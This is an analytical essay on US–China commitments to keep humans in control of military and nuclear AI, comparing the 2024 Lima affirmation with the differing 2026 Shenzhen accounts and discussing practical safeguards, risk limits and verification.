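Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, in southern China, on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways, using "SI" for super intelligence:

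1. "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
2. AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
3. "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different commitments. An air-defence system in automatic mode makes a military decision without a human each time it fires, so the first version would seem to forbid it. The third version would allow it if a person had ordered the operation, and would also allow a drone that picks its own targets if a general had launched the campaign. The first version is much stricter than current American rules on autonomous weapons, which do not require a human in the loop. The third would probably change nothing, because no armed force is known to let software start a major operation.

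"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". A clerk who passes on a computer's order is involved in the operation without controlling it. Nobody has said where a "major" operation begins. An accidental war might begin with something minor, such as one uncrewed boat firing at another. Any human who then ordered a major operation would be responding to losses that the software had caused.

China's account is different again. In the official English readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and make sure it "always remains under human control". This covers every use of AI, without mentioning military operations. Xi was also urging both countries to act, whereas Bessent described something both leaders had agreed. In the fuller Chinese text, Yang and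 Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Trump names super intelligence as one field for cooperation, along with farm products and energy, but this text does not record a military commitment either.

The White House issued a fact sheet about the trip on the day of Bessent's interview, but news organisations reported Bessent's wording. According to Reuters, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, which is consistent with Bessent's account but much vaguer. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

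For now, the only evidence for the specific commitment is Bessent's account. He had just returned from the meeting, and there is no particular reason to think he invented it. But he is a treasury secretary who was summarising a conversation on television, and he called the understanding one of the trip's main achievements. Outsiders could compare two matching texts after Lima, but after Shenzhen they have three versions from one American official and a Chinese readout on a broader subject.

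| Statement | Who made it | What it requires of humans | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Control and involvement | All actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
| Lima, 2024 | United States and China | Control | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | General Assembly, without the support of any nuclear-weapon state | Control and oversight | NC3 systems |
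| Shenzhen, 2026, according to Bessent | United States and China | Involvement | In his narrowest version, launching a major military operation |
| Shenzhen, 2026, Chinese readout | Xi, addressing both countries | Control | AI in general |

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day. In a joint declaration, the three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Neither sentence mentions AI, and the dialogue has no date. It could still be useful, since it would bring Russia into talks on nuclear risk with the United States and China. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026.

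### Did the affirmation cost anything?

Ford's description of the affirmation as "low-hanging fruit" implies that neither side gave anything up. Most of the evidence supports him. The United States already had a broader policy, and American officers did not want a machine to replace the president. In China, the Communist Party keeps tight control of the armed forces, and its leaders would be unlikely to give software a power they do not give their generals. Neither country is known to have cancelled a programme or changed a procedure because of the affirmation. Four months after Lima, US Strategic Command told Congress about its plans to use AI to support nuclear decisions, which did not conflict with what Biden and Xi had said.

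A government that secretly planned an automatic launch system could have made the 2024 affirmation as easily as one that did not, so the affirmation is only weak evidence that no such system exists.

But a promise that was easy to make can still constrain a leader later. In ten years, a Chinese or American leader who is losing a conventional war might be tempted to make the kind of automated threat that Schwartz and Horowitz studied. Doing so would openly break the commitment, and allies and generals who opposed the threat could point to that. This might not stop a leader already prepared to risk nuclear war. The commitment is more likely to matter earlier, when officials are deciding whether to fund a system for making such threats.

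This is also a reason to make the promise before anyone is tempted to break it. If AI becomes clearly better than people at judging missile warnings, some officers may want to let it decide. A government that had already built such a system would find it much harder to make the promise.

China's refusal to endorse the Seoul document in September 2024 is some evidence that Beijing saw drawbacks in statements like the later affirmation, since endorsing the document could have gained it some goodwill. It may have refused because of the document's broader wording, or because other countries had drafted the text. Whatever the reason, American officials had to work to get the affirmation.

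The older sentence about nuclear war helps show how much such statements can do. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on it in Geneva in 1985. Two years later, their governments had agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres and signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. The leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated the sentence on 3 January 2022. Fifty-two days later, Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). The wording was the same both times, and what followed depended on what the governments wanted to do next.

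### Did later commitments build on it?

The more hopeful view is that Lima set a standard and that governments have been extending it. The best evidence is the UN resolution. The General Assembly could quote the United States and China agreeing on human control, which made the principle harder to dismiss as a Western demand or a campaign slogan. It then used that agreement to ask for more, including published policies and control over the systems that inform a decision.

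But none of the nuclear-weapon states, whose behaviour the resolution was meant to change, voted for it. The support of 118 governments can embarrass a nuclear power and may influence one in the long run, but none has yet promised anything more as a result.

The link between Lima and the 2026 meetings is harder to establish. The scope appears to have widened from nuclear weapons in 2024 to all major military operations in 2026. If Bessent's account is right, the Biden and Trump administrations have both reached an understanding with Xi about keeping humans in charge, even though Trump has reversed many of Biden's policies and his administration opposes international rules on AI.

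However, neither Bessent's reported remarks nor the Chinese readouts from Shenzhen mention the 2024 affirmation. The September agreement on an incident channel addresses a different problem, and rapid progress in AI would have given both governments reason to discuss the technology even if Biden and Xi had never met in Lima. The later statement is broader than the 2024 affirmation but looser, because it uses "involved" instead of "control" and has no agreed text. It would be a step backwards if officials treated human involvement as enough for nuclear weapons too. Nobody has suggested this, and the 2024 affirmation still stands, but the Trump administration has not publicly explained how the two statements fit together.

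On balance, the sceptics are right that there is almost no sign of the affirmation having direct effects. The hopeful view is right in a more limited way, because Lima produced a sentence that both governments published and others can quote, which is more than the Shenzhen understanding has produced so far. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call "constructive strategic stability", and they are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Either the plan or the meeting would be an opportunity to choose between the three versions Bessent described and put one in writing.

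## What human control requires in practice

Requiring an officer's approval adds no control if the officer would approve a machine's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, make this objection to the usual assurance that no machine will use lethal force without human approval. They argue that by the time an AI system prompts someone to approve or veto a strike, it is far too late. Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, likewise worries less about AI with authority over weapons than about AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true".

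Official assurances seldom address what human control requires in practice. In reports for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, and Russia said that human judgement played a "decisive role". *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) cites both statements and calls the principle necessary but clearly insufficient.

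### Five conditions

Human control matters most when the AI is wrong. The person in control needs time to check the AI's output, information that the AI did not produce, and enough training to recognise an error. They also need the authority to refuse to act on that output. If they are still unsure when time runs out, the default must be not to launch.

Information can fail this test without anyone realising, so Shanahan wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI. Training should include realistic false alarms. Authority to refuse means little if an officer must first prove that the computer is wrong. The default should be not to fire without a person's approval, unlike Patriot's automatic mode, which fires unless someone intervenes.

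A weakness in one condition can cancel out strength in the others. To stop an error, a person must have enough time, find independent evidence of the error, understand that evidence and act on it. If each step has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the person stops about 66% of errors. If the chance of finding independent evidence falls to 10%, the person stops only about 7%, even with good training.

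In a near miss in spring 2026, a human check worked, but very late. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) recounts a CNN story, based on four sources, about American special-operations analysts who used an AI chatbot to process intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and said the intelligence did not hold up. The military called off the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment. The analyst had the time and standing to stop the boarding, but others had already acted on the report.

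### One false alarm, two command centres

Two fictional countries use the same AI program to merge satellite and radar data. During a crisis, a faulty satellite sensor reports the heat of four missile launches. The program then mistakes weak radar echoes for warheads and reports an attack that will land in 30 minutes.

In the first country, the radar station also sends its unprocessed data to a crew who cannot see the program's conclusions, and they find no warheads. The crew has practised with faults like this one, and the duty officer can declare the warning unreliable without asking permission. Her colleagues report that the other side's leaders are appearing in public as usual. No launch order can go out without the president's approval. He learns that the sources disagree, and he waits because his submarines could still retaliate the next day.

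In the second country, the radar crew's screens show the program's merged picture, so when headquarters telephones to check, the crew repeats the program's mistake. In every exercise these officers remember, the warning turned out to be real, and anyone who wants to dispute a warning needs a superior's consent. The president joins the call after ten minutes and sees a ranked list of options. Most of his missiles are in silos, and an adviser tells him that he will lose them if he waits. He approves the option at the top. If he had said nothing, a standing order would have let the program launch anyway.

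Both presidents made a decision, so both governments could say that a human had been in the loop.

### A limit on the risk of the whole system

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that promising a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, because it prescribes one part of the system without limiting the chance of disaster. They propose instead the limit on accidental launches described earlier, for example 1 in 10 million per year, and would let each country decide how to meet it.

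The proposed approach is modeled on the regulation of civil nuclear power. American regulators used to require particular backup systems in reactors without explicitly considering how likely each accident was. A 1975 study began to quantify the risks, and by 1986 the regulators had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. An example of the approach is a requirement that a parachute open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically.

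The main tool is an event tree. An analyst starts with one failure, such as an AI system inventing threat data, and estimates the chance that each safeguard will miss it. Say the program invents an attack once every ten years. Backup systems miss one such error in 100, human operators miss one in 20 of those, and leaders launch in response to one in 50 of the warnings that reach them. The risk of an accidental launch is then:

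0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million per year

That risk is ten times the limit, even though people check the warning twice. If the operators see only the program's own output, as in the second command centre, they miss every error and the risk rises to 1 in 50,000. Backup systems that missed only one error in 1,000 would bring the original design's risk down to the limit, but the analyst would still have to add the risks from every other kind of failure.

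Nobody has launched a nuclear weapon by accident in about 80 years, but that record is consistent with a risk of nearly 4% a year, so it cannot show that a system meets the limit. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods capture human error and organisational culture poorly, so they would also keep several layers of safeguards. They add that even if the calculation proves impossible, the attempt will have shown how little a promise of human control guarantees.

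The method is more convincing as a way to compare designs than as proof that any one design is safe. An analyst who doesn't know whether a system's risk is 1 in a million or 1 in 1,000 may still be able to show that a separate radar line would cut that risk by a large factor.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to keep AI out of certain functions. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants early-warning algorithms to have no physical connection to launch authority. He would also ban AI-assisted software from selecting nuclear targets, whether in peacetime plans or during a war. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* advises against using AI for automated retaliatory launch and calls fully autonomous nuclear weapons highly risky. Shanahan expects prohibitions on AI agents to be much harder to enforce than directions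 to perform a task, so physical separation is safer than relying on instructions.

A ban gives up whatever the AI would have done well. For example, a ban on targeting software could rule out Ford's idea of using AI to find options that kill fewer people. Such a ban is also hard to define, because it is unclear whether the machine learning that already sorts satellite images for planners counts as selecting targets.

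Separate channels would bring people sensor data that no program has merged or filtered. Using different equipment and suppliers for each channel makes it less likely that one fault will affect them all. But the extra lines and crews cost money, and the crews must stay skilled at work that software usually does. Extra lines also give intruders more ways in. Sometimes the channels will disagree because the AI has spotted a real missile that the crew missed, and resolving the disagreement will use up part of the leader's time.

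Testing should cover the people as well as the software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulated attacks on the system and its crew together. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* proposes training for commanders as well as operators, and reliability standards for military purchases. These measures delay useful tools, and realistic tests may need highly secret data. A software update could make earlier test results unreliable. Shanahan cautions that no current simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

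Automatic barriers could keep a mistake in a conventional operation from spreading to nuclear forces. Kimball fears that, as the Pentagon integrates its conventional and nuclear command systems, misconfigured software meant for conventional forces could cause the accidental use of a nuclear weapon. One barrier might reject any message from a battle-management network to a nuclear unit unless a designated person had released it. Another might require separate approval for conventional strikes on sites that could serve an opponent's nuclear forces.

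These barriers would slow operations, and a commander losing aircraft to missiles from a protected site would want an exception. In his reply to Sisson, Sun Chenghao argues that entanglement may make technical separation impractical or even counterproductive. He would put more effort into interpreting an opponent's activity during a crisis.

All these safeguards have to work in the time available, and a change in force posture could provide more time. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation and agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A country that planned to retaliate only after an attack had landed could give its leader hours instead of minutes to decide. It would have to accept that it might lose its silo-based missiles, and pay for submarines and communications that could survive the attack. The United States would also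 have to win over allies who count on American nuclear weapons to deter a conventional invasion.

This is probably the most valuable safeguard for countries that can now launch on warning, because it removes the deadline that makes the other checks hard. It may also be the hardest to obtain. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds nuclear-armed countries "doubling down on deterrence rather than cooperation".

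### Proposals between states

A country can adopt most of these safeguards alone, but it needs its rival's help to agree on what counts as an accident. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief for part of the Biden administration, contributed eight proposals to the same Brookings–Tsinghua exchange as Sun:

1. a shared catalogue of AI failures and incidents;
2. agreed definitions of dangerous actions, such as deliberately or accidentally disabling a system;
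3. an exchange of testing principles and documentation methods, but not code;
4. advance notice of peacetime exercises with AI-enabled forces, and a report afterwards on safety lessons;
5. standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled system has an unintended effect;
6. protection of official channels against AI-generated voices and messages;
7. explicit human authorisation for any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters;
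8. a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command.

Human authorisation in routine encounters is the most immediately useful of these. It would have required a person to approve each shot in the earlier example of two uncrewed boats. But it would apply only in peacetime, and an operator could still approve a bad shot.

In September 2026 Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, published further proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed that AI should never decide independently to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also called for a shared definition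 of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the term for different levels of autonomy.

Kahl's pledge would rule out AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command even if a human ordered them, which Sisson's would allow. The victim might find such an attack just as threatening as an unauthorised one. Kahl's version is therefore safer, but each side would have to give up a tool it might want in a war, and the pledge would still allow cyberattacks that did not use AI.

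Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, on which one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, doubts China would use it quickly. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A government could also attack deliberately and then call the attack an accident. The claim would be more believable if the government making it stopped the operation and helped the victim remove the software.

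The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September raises similar questions. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat, or whether one side could set the threshold for an alert alone. In mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

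In September, an editorial in the Arms Control Association's journal, *Arms Control Today*, called on all the major nuclear powers to commit formally to human control, hold technical talks on automated barriers, have military officials report regularly and allow independent audits. Kimball had suggested in July that states report to a standing group of experts from different countries. *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, 2026), published in the journal in November, argued that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". Independent audits would be the most demanding of these measures, because auditors would need access to some of a country's most closely guarded systems.

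### Verification

Arms control has traditionally dealt with objects that inspectors or satellites can count. Kimball estimates that the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 strategic launchers and that China has about 550, including empty silos. He thinks countries could check a freeze on these numbers remotely. But satellites cannot count copies of a program or show whether the program needs a person's approval to act.

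Kahl writes that systems are hard to tell apart because the same AI software may run on civilian and military networks, and a drone or satellite with AI may look exactly like one without it. Inspectors could examine the code, but they would also have to establish that the real command centre used the same version and would not change it after they left. Close inspection might also show a rival how to attack the system. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify that other countries keep humans in control.

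Partial evidence is still possible.

| What a country could share | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Launch procedures | Which steps require a person, and how many people must agree | Whether crews follow the procedures, or whether a secret automatic mode exists |
| Exercises with foreign observers | That a crew can question a false alarm and refuse to pass it on | Whether the crew would do so in a war, or whether real command centres use the same equipment |
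| Advance notice of exercises | That unusual activity was planned, since satellites can check its time and place | Which software took part, and how much it did without approval |
| Testing methods | That engineers know which failures to look for | The results, or whether the military tested the version it uses |

Each of these measures has drawbacks. A government could stage an exercise to mislead observers, though keeping up a false impression over many years would be harder. Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the people watching the sensors. Norway's notice of its 1995 research rocket launch did not reach Russia's radar operators. Sharing test methods could help a rival improve its own weapons or guess which weaknesses the tests had missed.

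Testing methods may still be the easiest place to start. Perry World House points out that much of the technology comes from private companies, so its testing standards are already partly public and easier to mention in an agreement than a secret military programme. The United States and China plan to exchange practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes their new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and improve communication. They have no means of verification or enforcement.

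A government can learn more about its own systems than it could show a rival. Sun suggests regular reports on cases in which an AI system's decisions differed significantly from what people expected. Officials with security clearance could compare these reports with what the crew did and find out whether anyone had challenged the system's decisions. This could reveal that an American safeguard was not working, though it would not reassure Beijing or Moscow.

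Physical arrangements are easier for outsiders to check than software. If a country stores its warheads many kilometres from its missiles, a faulty program cannot launch them within minutes. An opponent with good intelligence might be able to confirm the separation without inspecting a command centre. In a crisis, however, the opponent might also see the warheads moving towards the missiles and conclude that an attack was coming.
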